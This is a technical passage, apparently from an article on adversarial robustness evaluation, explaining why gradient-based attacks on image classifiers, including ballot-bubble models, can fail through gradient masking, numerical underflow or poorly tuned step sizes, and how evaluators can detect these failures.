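Masking often causes attack failures, but either can occur without the other. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) distinguishes failures caused by the model's gradients from failures caused by how the attack is run. In an example of the second kind, many attack programs return the last image they reached, even if it does not fool the model and an earlier one did. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes from tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that some attacks fail even without masking, for reasons other than robustness.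 Conversely, an attacker can defeat a masked model by computing the perturbations on a different network.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied masking that follows from the design of a defence, which they call obfuscated gradients. They contrast it with masking that a network learns during training, as in one-step adversarial training. They describe three kinds and a way around each:

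- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because some operation has no usable derivative or because the calculation is numerically unstable. The attacker runs the model as usual but substitutes a smooth approximation of the troublesome operation when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the model or its input. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
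- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as a defence that feeds a network's output back into it many times. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of new variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially. One warning sign of obfuscated gradients it lists is that a larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

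Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three reasons why attacks can also miss errors in conventionally trained networks.

1. The loss is so close to zero that the computer cannot calculate its gradient accurately. Correcting for this lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 6.3% to 0.1%.
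2. The perturbation switches units on or off, so the gradient at the original image describes a different set of active units. In one network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and 20.6% of the max-pooling units. This affects large single steps most. On a network that reads house numbers, smoothing these units during the gradient calculation lowered FGSM accuracy from 49.7% to 39.7%, but PGD accuracy by only 0.3 points.
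3. The attack needs more iterations than the evaluator allowed. A network trained with excessive weight decay (a penalty on large weights) scored 7.1% against PGD with 5 steps, but less than 0.1% with 100 steps.

A near-zero loss is clearly a case of gradient masking. Running too few iterations is better described as attack failure, since the attack can find the errors by following the same gradients for longer.

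Lee and Chandrakasan also measured how much these causes matter in one case where the true accuracy was known. For an MNIST network trained to be provably robust, exact verification gave an accuracy of 52.4% at a budget of 0.4. Accuracy measured with PGD was 55.0%, which fell to 54.1% after corrections for a near-zero loss and for switching units. The corrections therefore removed about a third of the gap, and something else caused the rest.

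### How certainty removes the gradient

Cross-entropy loss can be written in terms of the logits z:

L = −z_y + log( Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1 for the correct class, and p_k for every other class

where p_k is the model's probability for class k. In other words, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, with a label of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For the logits (2, 1, 0) from the first section, with the first class correct, it is about (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). If the model is certain and right, the probabilities are (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is (0, 0, 0).

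Software computes the gradient at the pixels by working backwards from these numbers, layer by layer. If they are all zero, every pixel's gradient is also zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the image. The same may have happened in the credit-card study.

With only two classes, such as marked and blank, the result simplifies. Let m be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient at the image is

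∇ₓL = −p_w · ∇ₓm, with p_w = 1 / (1 + e^m)

where p_w is the probability of the wrong class. In exact arithmetic p_w is never zero, and since FGSM and PGD discard the gradient's size, even a tiny p_w would do no harm. The problem arises only when the computer rounds p_w to zero.

Large logits make vanishing gradients more likely. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the gradient vanish. They tested a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

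Training without weight decay lets the weights and logits grow large. On a small CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, Lee and Chandrakasan found that correcting for the near-zero loss lowered FGSM accuracy by 8.7 points without weight decay and by 4.5 points with it. Mahmood and colleagues trained their SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 networks without weight decay, on a task easy enough for nearly perfect accuracy, so very large logits are unsurprising.

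### Two ballot images

Mahmood and colleagues illustrate the rounding with two images that look similar and both count as marks. For image A, ResNet-20 outputs the logits 49.218 and −48.582, a difference of m = 97.8, and the gradient is zero. For image B, the logits are 18.516 and −18.059, a difference of m = 36.6, and the gradient is not zero.

The networks use single precision, a 32-bit format for numbers. The smallest normal number in this format is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Below that are the subnormal numbers, which go down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ but have fewer accurate digits. As m grows, the two parts of the gradient disappear at different points:

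| Difference m | Effect in single precision |
|---|---|
| Above about 17.3 | The correct class's probability rounds to 1, so its part of the gradient is zero |
| Above about 87.3 | The wrong class's probability becomes subnormal |
| Above about 104 | The wrong class's probability rounds to zero |

Image B is past the first threshold, so the correct class's part of the gradient is already zero. Mahmood and colleagues print that class's probability as 0.9999999, but 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ rounds to exactly 1 in single precision. The wrong class's probability, 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, is still far above the smallest normal number, so the attack can use it to raise the wrong logit, but it has no gradient information for lowering the correct one. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies such rounding errors and derives a scaling factor for the logits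 that minimises them.

Image A is between the second and third thresholds. Mahmood and colleagues say that dividing e^(−48.582) by e^(49.218) underflows to zero. The quotient is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, roughly 240 times the smallest subnormal number. Single precision can represent it, so the division gives zero only if the hardware or software replaces subnormal numbers with zero. PyTorch, which the study used, offers this replacement as an optional setting for CPUs, according to its *torch.set_flush_denormal* page. The experiments ran on GPUs, and the study does not report how they treated subnormal numbers.

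Image A's gradient could still disappear later in the calculation. By default, PyTorch performs convolutions on the graphics processors in TF32, a faster format that keeps 10 binary digits of the fraction instead of 23. The smallest positive number such a format could hold is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴¹, about 34 times image A's remaining probability. Unless the last layers enlarge the gradient considerably, it rounds to zero at the first convolution it reaches on the way back to the image. Limited precision can therefore produce the zero, as Mahmood and colleagues say, but their division does not demonstrate it.

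### Margin losses

An attacker can avoid the problem by choosing a loss that does not depend on the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's loss, in the form Croce and Hein use, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class:

CW = max over wrong classes of zⱼ − z_y

This is a margin loss. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and its gradient with respect to the two logits is always +1 and −1, however confident the model is. The loss is −1 for logits of (2, 1, 0) and −100 when those logits are multiplied by 100, so an extreme scale could in principle still cause numerical problems.

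Croce and Hein's own version, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), removes the scale by dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = (max over wrong classes of zⱼ − z_y) / (z₁ₛₜ − z₃ᵣ_d)

Its value is −0.5 for both sets of logits. Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.5% with DLR. The last two are close on average, but on one model the Carlini–Wagner loss produced a weaker attack, with robust accuracy 21 points higher than with DLR.

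Margin losses also have a drawback. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that attacks using a loss on the logits progress more slowly than those using cross-entropy, although cross-entropy restricts where the attack can search. An evaluator can run both attacks and count an image as misclassified if either succeeds.

A ballot-bubble classifier has only two classes, so it has no third-highest logit. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator of DLR, which is the Carlini–Wagner loss described above.

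With two classes, the choice between cross-entropy and this margin loss should not affect an ℓ∞ attack in exact arithmetic. The two losses rise and fall together, and their gradients have the same signs. APGD uses only gradient signs and comparisons between loss values, so it would take the same path with either loss from the same starting point. Any difference between the two in the ballot experiments must come from rounding, random starts or the software.

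### The ballot experiments

Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of model on greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels. The simplest was a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters. The others were three convolutional networks (a three-layer SimpleCNN, ResNet-20 and VGG-16) and two vision transformers (CaiT and Twins). They trained one version of each model on Gray-B, a set of 42,679 blank and filled bubbles, and another on Gray-C, which adds 423,703 artificial "swatches" meant to resemble ambiguous marks.

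The swatches are random noise. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) later switched to a dataset with synthetic pen rests, ticks, crosses and scribbles. The Gray-C results below come from models trained on noise, so they may not carry over to models trained on more realistic marks.

For each model, the researchers picked 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly. They attacked these digitally using APGD at six ℓ∞ budgets, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the models trained on Gray-C.

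| Model and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, margin | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
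| SimpleCNN, margin | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SVM, either loss | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |

ResNet-20's accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7%, so the cross-entropy attack must have missed errors on at least 47.9% of the images at 16/255. The actual share is 64.7%, because the attack using the margin loss found an error for every image within 4/255. VGG-16 requires no second attack, because the cross-entropy attack had already found an error for every image at 64/255. True accuracy at 255/255 is therefore zero, and the attack missed errors on exactly 45.3% of the images at that budget.

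Masking can also occur when the curve looks ordinary. The accuracy of Twins, trained on Gray-C, fell steeply under the cross-entropy attack, to 24.3% at 4/255 and zero at every larger budget. With the margin loss, its accuracy at 4/255 was only 1.1%, so the cross-entropy attack had missed adversarial examples for at least 23% of the images at that budget.

### A real plateau beside a false one

The SVM and SimpleCNN both level off at about 50%, but for different reasons. The SVM's plateau between 4/255 and 16/255 is real, because FGSM finds the worst case for a linear model with two classes. APGD's first step reaches the same image as long as the gradient is not zero, and Mahmood and colleagues found no zero gradients when they checked the SVM on 1,000 bubbles.

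The explanation is the same as for the grey cards in the section on saturation. In a separate digital test using only blank bubbles, the SVM's accuracy was already zero at 4/255, so the half of the images that survived must be the filled bubbles. One of them fails by 32/255 and all the rest by 64/255. Athalye and colleagues say that a significantly larger budget should bring significantly higher success, but the SVM is an example where a budget four times as large genuinely brings no more success.

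SimpleCNN's accuracy at 16/255 is 50.0% with both losses. At 32/255, the margin loss also finds errors in all the filled bubbles, while accuracy with cross-entropy only falls to 49.8%. The cross-entropy curves for SimpleCNN and the SVM look almost identical at 16/255 and 32/255, so those two points don't show which plateau is false.

The gradients at the original images do show it. Mahmood and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles and counted how many had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step. They did this for three of the six models. Set beside the APGD results at 255/255, where the margin loss reduced every one of these models to zero, the counts largely predict where the cross-entropy curves end:

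| Model and training set | Images with zero gradient at the start | Accuracy at 255/255, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, either set | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | 17.9% | 64.4% |

For SimpleCNN, all the zero gradients occurred on images that the cross-entropy attack failed to change. The curve for the Gray-B version of ResNet-20 stayed flat at 100%, even at a budget large enough to replace the whole image.

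FGSM with cross-entropy reduced the accuracy of the Gray-B version of ResNet-20 to 50.0% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255. This doesn't fit a gradient of zero for every original image, because FGSM would then have returned them all unchanged. Evidently, either some gradients in that run were not zero or its code treated zeros differently. PyTorch's *numerical accuracy* page warns that results can differ between processors even for identical inputs, and a number as small as image A's probability is especially sensitive to such differences. An evaluator should therefore count zero gradients in the same run and on the same hardware as the attack.

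### Earlier cases in undefended networks

Lee and Chandrakasan described this phenomenon in classifiers without a defence in 2020. They found that many of the images on which attacks failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸, and stressed that the problem was common in conventionally trained networks, not only in defences designed to mask gradients. Mahmood and colleagues later wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to observe it in undefended classifiers.

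*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) reports vanishing gradients in quantized networks, which store their numbers in very few bits to save memory and time. Quantization is not a defence, but it made these networks look robust. Rescaling the logits brought the attack's success rate close to 100%.

The claim to be first is therefore wrong as stated, but the effect is much larger in the ballot results. Across eight ordinary networks at 4/255, Lee and Chandrakasan's correction for near-zero loss lowered accuracy under PGD by at most 6.2 points. On the Gray-B version of ResNet-20 at 255/255, changing the loss lowered accuracy under APGD by 100 points. Lee and Chandrakasan's comparison also used only one budget, so it could not have shown a reversal.

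### Why masking might grow with the budget

Mahmood and colleagues attribute the non-monotonic curves to the difficulty of estimating gradients on these datasets. This explains why the attack fails, but not why it fails more often at larger budgets. The gradient at the original image is the same at every budget, so if the attack got stuck only there, it would fail on the same images each time and the curve would be flat.

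PGD behaved in just this way on the Gray-C version of ResNet-20. The table compares it with APGD and FGSM, all using cross-entropy.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| APGD | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 75.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 64.2% | 48.0% |

PGD's accuracy is close to 17.9%, the share of images with a zero gradient at the start, and the small difference could easily come from using different images. APGD must have failed on many other images whose gradients were usable at first.

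One hypothesis is that APGD's first step reaches a point where the gradient is zero. That step has length 2ε, which is enough to move every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its permitted range, wherever it starts. At 16/255 the attack therefore lands four times as far from the original image as at 4/255. If the network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1 there, the gradient rounds to zero. Hein and colleagues' theorem about confidence far from the training data makes this plausible, although bounded pixel values limit how far it applies.

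The FGSM results offer some support. FGSM also jumps to the edge of the perturbation set, and between 16/255 and 64/255 the model's accuracy under FGSM is within about two points of its accuracy under APGD, so APGD's later steps seem to have achieved almost nothing at those budgets.

One difficulty with this explanation is that APGD halves its step when progress stalls and restarts from the best image so far, which should let it recover from a bad first step. However, it picks the best image by comparing losses, and in single precision the cross-entropy loss itself rounds to zero once m exceeds about 17, so APGD may be unable to tell which images are more promising.

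The other difficulty is that APGD did 16 points worse than FGSM at 255/255. If it had started from the original image with the same gradient, its first step would have produced the FGSM image, and it should have kept any misclassification it found there. It may have used a random start instead. Random starts spread further from the original as the budget grows, so they could land in regions where the model is certain before the attack takes its first step.

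PGD's flat curve would be evidence against the hypothesis if PGD's step size had also grown with the budget, but Mahmood and colleagues do not give the step size for this comparison. There is even less evidence about VGG-16, because it was not among the three models whose zero gradients they counted.

A few more runs on the same images could test the hypothesis:

- Start from the original image and record the gradient before and after the first step. If the hypothesis is right, about 47% of the images at 16/255 should have a usable gradient before the step and a zero gradient after it.
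- Keep the first step at 8/255, the length APGD uses at a budget of 4/255, while the budget grows. Accuracy should then stay near 17%. If it still rises to 65%, the length of the first step is not the cause.
- Repeat the attack at each budget with and without a random start. If accuracy rises only with the random start, the attack is probably getting stuck before it takes its first step.

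## Iterative attacks that fail to use a large budget

An iterative attack can miss errors even when a model's gradients are usable. Its steps may be too few, too short or too long for the perturbation set. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks with default settings may work badly on a new defence, because the attacks' developers tuned those settings on older defences. Similarly, settings that work well at a budget of 8/255 may produce a plateau or a reversal in measured accuracy loss at 64/255.

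### Steps that never reach the edge

In the ℓ∞ norm, each PGD step changes a pixel by at most α, so T steps change it by at most αT. If the attack starts at the original image and the budget ε is at least αT, no step can leave the perturbation set. The projection then has no effect, and the attack follows the same path at every such budget. For a deterministic model, the measured curve is therefore exactly flat from ε = αT onwards.

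With α = 2/255 and T = 10, a pixel can move at most 20/255, so the curve is flat from that budget onward. Runs at 20/255, 32/255 and 64/255 return identical images. The same settings are reasonable at 8/255, where a pixel can reach the edge in four steps and has six left for changes of direction. A pixel moves the full 20/255 only if all ten steps push it the same way. If two of them go backwards, it ends up 12/255 from its original value. An evaluator can detect the problem by measuring the largest pixel change in the attacked images. If it never exceeds 20/255 at a budget of 64/255, the attack is not using most of its budget.

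With a random start, the curve is no longer exactly flat, because the starting point depends on ε, but the attack still can't move any further. Crossing a pixel's permitted range, from −ε to +ε, takes 2ε/α steps, which is eight steps at 8/255 and 64 at 64/255. With ten steps from a random start, about 31% of pixels can reach a given edge of the range at 32/255, and about 16% can at 64/255.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* re-examines a defence that combined several networks trained to differ from one another. The original evaluation used an attack with ten steps of 0.003 at a budget of 0.031. The attack could move a pixel by at most 0.030, nearly the whole budget, and only if every step went in the same direction. Accuracy on 100 test images was 48% under this attack and fell to 0% with 100 steps.

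Another evaluation left out the sign function, so each step was α times the gradient. The gradients were so small that 50 steps barely moved the input, and measured accuracy was 77%. Restoring the sign function and using 100 steps reduced measured accuracy to 1%.

### Steps that grow with the budget

Many evaluators make the step size a fixed fraction of ε so that the step size doesn't limit the attack's reach at large budgets. A fixed number of steps can then travel equally far relative to any budget, but the steps become coarser as the budget grows.

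Take an image with one pixel, and suppose that brightening it by t gives the margin

m(t) = |100t − 5.5| − 1

The model is wrong only for t between 0.045 and 0.065, where the margin is negative. The attack starts at t = 0 and takes ten steps of size ε/4, each in whichever direction lowers the margin.

| Budget | Step size | Changes that the attack tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | No error exists |
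| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | Found |
| 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.04, 0.08, … | Missed |
| 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Found |
| 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08, 0, 0.08, 0, … | Missed |

At 0.24, a step happens to land in the error region. At any budget above 0.26, the first step jumps over the region and the second returns to the original image, so the attack fails however many steps it takes. On a test set of such images with error regions of different widths, the attack would miss the narrower regions first as the budget grew, so measured accuracy could rise.

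Real images have thousands of pixel values, so an attack rarely moves back and forth along a single line. It may also find wide error regions further out. Coarse steps are therefore most likely to cause a reversal when the errors near the original are narrow and the distant ones are hard to find. The problem does occur in practice: in *TabAttackBench*, one attack's success fell at large budgets until the researchers adjusted its step size.

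Running the attack longer doesn't necessarily help. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. They also added momentum, which carries part of each move into the next. With every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value APGD reached.

### Noisy starts, local maxima and lost solutions

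A random start at a large budget adds a lot of noise to the image but may do little to lower the margin. Consider a linear model of a CIFAR-10 image in which all 3,072 weights have the same size w. Moving every pixel by ε in the most harmful direction lowers the margin by 3,072wε. Random noise of up to ε per pixel typically changes the margin by only about √(3,072/3) · wε = 32wε, because most of its effects cancel out. At a budget of 64/255, the noise moves the average pixel by 32/255 but changes the margin only about as much as moving every pixel by 0.7/255 in the most harmful direction. The gradient steps therefore have to produce nearly all of the reduction in margin, and they start from a noisy image. A real network is not linear, so noise can do more damage than this.

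An attack can also stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than somewhere else in the perturbation set. *Indicators of Attack Failure* tests for this by removing the budget, so that misclassified images certainly exist. On five published robust models, unlimited APGD still failed on two to five of the ten images tested, and on a sixth model it failed on all ten. The paper concludes that the evaluations of these models at 8/255 are unreliable. The tests prove that APGD can get stuck, but they are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear, because a search without limits covers very different images from a search within 8/255 and may get stuck at local maxima that the smaller search would never reach.

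Cross-entropy loss can also be higher on an image the model classifies correctly than on one it misclassifies. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example at 8/255, where one altered version of an image had a loss of 1.196 and did not fool the model, while another had a loss of 1.057 and did. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the paper reports 190 images on which PGD failed and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack succeeded. PGD's altered versions of these images had a higher cross-entropy loss, on average, than C&W's.

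Some attacks reach a point that the model misclassifies and then step away from it. In the one-pixel example at a budget of 0.08, the attack reaches 0.06, where the model is wrong, at its third step. It then alternates between 0.04, where the model is right, and 0.06. Code that returns the last point reports a failure after ten steps, when the attack is at 0.04, but would report a success after nine or eleven.

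This mistake can also make an attack succeed at a small budget and fail at a larger one. At a budget of 0.05, the attack reaches the edge of the allowed region after four steps. The model is wrong there, and the projection holds the attack in place for the remaining six steps, so code that returns the last point reports a success. At 0.08, the attack has room to leave the error region, and the same code reports a failure.

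In 2022, *Indicators of Attack Failure* found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) can discard an altered image that fools the model and return one that doesn't. In its reruns of two published evaluations, this happened for 23% of the test images in one and 33% in the other. Both defences had noisy gradients, which make this failure more likely. A simple fix is to check the prediction after every step and save any altered image that fools the model.

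### How APGD sets its step size

Croce and Hein designed APGD so that the user chooses only the number of iterations. It begins with a step size of 2ε and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
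2. The step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. It also uses momentum, combining 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one in each update. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint up to iteration 93, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64. At a budget of 32/255, this is a drop from 64 brightness levels to half a level.

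In the one-pixel example at a budget of 0.32, PGD with steps of 0.08 never found the error. APGD starts with steps of 0.64, which overshoot badly, so it halves them to 0.32, 0.16 and then 0.08. At 0.08 it finds a better point than the original, and with steps of 0.04 it moves to t = 0.04. The next halving gives steps of 0.02, and the first of these lands on 0.06, inside the error region. (This ignores momentum, which changes the exact points.)

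APGD therefore removes the reach limit and usually avoids steps that stay too coarse. It also largely avoids the last-point error because it returns the point with the highest loss. With cross-entropy, however, the model may still classify that point correctly, as in the example from the SDM paper, so saving every misclassified image is still worthwhile. APGD can also stop at a local maximum, and it cannot follow a gradient that has vanished.

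At ordinary budgets, APGD's average advantage over PGD is modest. Croce and Hein also ran six versions of PGD on the 43 models from the previous section. With cross-entropy, the version that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%, less than a percentage point above APGD's figure. APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 of the models. Most of the models on which it did worse had masked gradients, and a constant step of 2ε worked best on those.

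APGD still needs enough iterations to try its smaller step sizes. Standard AutoAttack runs it for 100 iterations, but the Torchattacks documentation gives defaults of ten iterations and one restart. In ten iterations, APGD can take only one or two steps at most of the step sizes it tries.

### A plateau that belongs to the attack

Liu and colleagues proposed an attack called sequential difference maximization (SDM) and compared it with PGD, APGD and C&W at several budgets. The table shows attack success rates under ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The model is a 34-layer residual network adversarially trained with PGD. The success rates appear to include images that the model misclassified before the attack, so subtracting them from 100% gives robust accuracy.

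| Attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 60.78% | 81.83% | 93.97% | 98.27% | 99.56% | 99.92% |
| C&W | 63.18% | 79.71% | 86.91% | 88.89% | 89.03% | 89.03% |
| APGD | 61.20% | 82.81% | 94.79% | 98.74% | 99.71% | 99.96% |
| SDM | 64.29% | 84.50% | 94.94% | 98.66% | 99.61% | 99.92% |

C&W's success rate levels off at 89.03% for budgets from 2.5 to 3.0. This plateau is caused by the attack, since APGD succeeded on 99.96% of the test images at 3.0, which means C&W missed errors on at least 10.93% of them. Someone who had run only C&W might wrongly conclude that 11% of the images were robust at these budgets. Comparing the two attacks at a budget of 0.5 would not have revealed the problem, because C&W was stronger than APGD there.

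The number of steps doesn't explain it. Each attack had 500 iterations in total, which APGD divided into ten restarts of 50. At a budget of 1.0 the step size was 0.2, so 15 iterations could cover a distance of 3.0. The model's gradients were evidently usable, because plain PGD reached 99.92%.

A likelier cause is the goal that C&W pursues. Carlini and Wagner designed their ℓ2 attack to find the smallest change that fools a model, so it minimises

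‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

where δ is the perturbation, m is the margin and c sets how much fooling the model matters compared with keeping the change small. Suppose the margin starts at 3 and falls by 2 for each unit of distance, so that the model fails beyond a distance of 1.5. With c = 1, the sum at a distance r is r² + 3 − 2r, which is smallest at r = 1. The attack stops there with a margin of 1 left, and a larger budget makes no difference. With c = 2, it would get as far as the decision boundary.

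Carlini and Wagner's original method avoids this problem by trying many values of c for each image. Liu and colleagues adapted the attack by projecting its result back into the budget, as PGD does, but they don't report the value of c or how they chose it. A single value that was too small would explain both the early lead and the later plateau, because at small budgets the projection limits the perturbation before the distance penalty does. To test this, an evaluator could measure the size of the failed perturbations at a budget of 3.0. If they are all well below 3.0, the penalty probably kept them small.

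C&W did not plateau under ℓ∞ budgets and reached 99.16% at 24/255 on the same dataset, so its ℓ2 plateau is not a general weakness of the approach. Liu and colleagues state that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget, but in their table APGD is slightly ahead at budgets of 2.0 and above.

### Checking that a search has converged

An evaluator should check convergence at the largest budget on the plot, where the search is hardest. The simplest check is to double the number of steps. If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged. If accuracy stays the same, the attack may still be stuck in a cycle, as in the one-pixel example at 0.32, so the run is worth repeating with a smaller step size too. With a fixed step size, doubling the steps also doubles the attack's reach. If limited reach caused a plateau that began at 20/255, the plateau should then begin at 40/255.

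Restarts help when success depends on where the search begins. If each run has a 10% chance of finding an error on a particular image, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of finding at least one. One run should begin at the original image, since random starts at a large budget may all be far from the nearest error. Splitting a fixed number of iterations among too many restarts can leave each run too short to succeed. Liu and colleagues tested APGD with 20 iterations in total, split among five restarts of four steps each. They conclude that APGD performs poorly with only 20 iterations, but the split probably accounts for some of the poor performance.

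The evaluator can also start the search at a larger budget from the best point found at a smaller one. If that point already fools the model, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, if the code keeps the best point, the final loss cannot be lower than it was at the smaller budget. The first steps must still be small enough not to skip errors near the starting point. In the one-pixel example, the search at 0.04 ends at t = 0.04, just short of the error region. From there, a step of 0.02 lands in the region, but a step of 0.08 jumps over it.

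The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber et al., 2019) starts from a real image that the model puts in a different class from the original. It searches the line between the two images for the decision boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original to make the change as small as possible. The search doesn't use the budget, so measured accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

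At ε = 0.33, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 60.1% accuracy under PGD and 49.1% under the boundary attack, so PGD missed errors on at least 11% of the images. Brendel and colleagues had tuned PGD's settings extensively, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under the two attacks differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

### More iterations on 42 vision encoders

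An unfinished search overstates accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on the model. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, SDM succeeded on 56.9% of images with 10 iterations, 58.3% with 20 and 58.8% with 500. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences among ordinary models in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. The "budget" in their title is the number of attack iterations, and they kept ε fixed at 0.25 in the ℓ2 norm.

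They tested 42 vision encoders (pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features), each with an added linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes. They ran PGD with step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10, using five starts for each, and kept the strongest perturbation from these runs or a one-step attack. They compared 10-step runs with 200-step runs.

The extra steps lowered the measured survival rate by at least 20 percentage points for 17 of the 42 encoders. The rate for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, so an evaluator who stopped at ten steps would have overestimated its robustness by more than 50 points, even at this small perturbation budget. The rate for DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer that had learned its features without labels, fell by only 2.0 points. Four adversarially trained encoders, tested separately, showed no drop.

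The survival rate after ten steps gave no hint of which encoders would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 1 would mean that both put the encoders in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. A measure that Huang and colleagues call drift did much better, with a correlation of 0.811:

drift = (margin drop from PGD − margin drop from one step) / drop predicted by the gradient

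If the gradient at the original image predicts a drop of 4, one step achieves 3 and ten-step PGD achieves 5, drift is 0.5. High drift means that the iterative attack gained a lot by changing direction, which suggests that it may gain more with further steps. If an evaluator could run 200-step tests on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest median drift would find 11 of the 17 that collapsed. Choosing those with the highest survival rates would find five, about as many as choosing at random. Limiting the 200-step tests saves compute, because running the attacks on all the encoders took 41.03 GPU-hours with 200 steps and 2.15 with ten.

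Even 200 steps were not always enough. The researchers extended the attack to 500 steps on five encoders chosen to cover a range of drift values. Among images where the single step had fallen far short of the gradient's prediction and drift was high, 283 had survived 200 steps, and 79 of these failed at 500. Where both the shortfall and the drift were small, none of the 478 images that had survived 200 steps failed at 500.

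The survival rates may still be too high for two other reasons. First, Huang and colleagues compared the correct class only with the class that ranked second before the attack, so an image misclassified as a third class could count as a survivor. When they allowed any wrong class, the correlation between drift and collapse was nearly the same, at 0.797. Second, they kept only the final point of each PGD run, so a run could have reached a misclassified point and then moved away from it, although ten separate runs per image make this less likely to affect the result.

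## Cases where a larger perturbation does work less well

A reversal can also accurately describe a fixed attack procedure if the attack optimises one thing and the evaluation measures another. For example, an attack may raise a classifier's loss on a digital image, while the evaluation tests the classifier on a printed and scanned copy. Larger perturbations may then do less damage than smaller ones even if the search works perfectly.

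### Size and allowance

A larger perturbation can be less effective than a smaller one. Raising the budget ε, the maximum perturbation size allowed, cannot make the best available attack less effective, because the attacker can still use any smaller perturbation.

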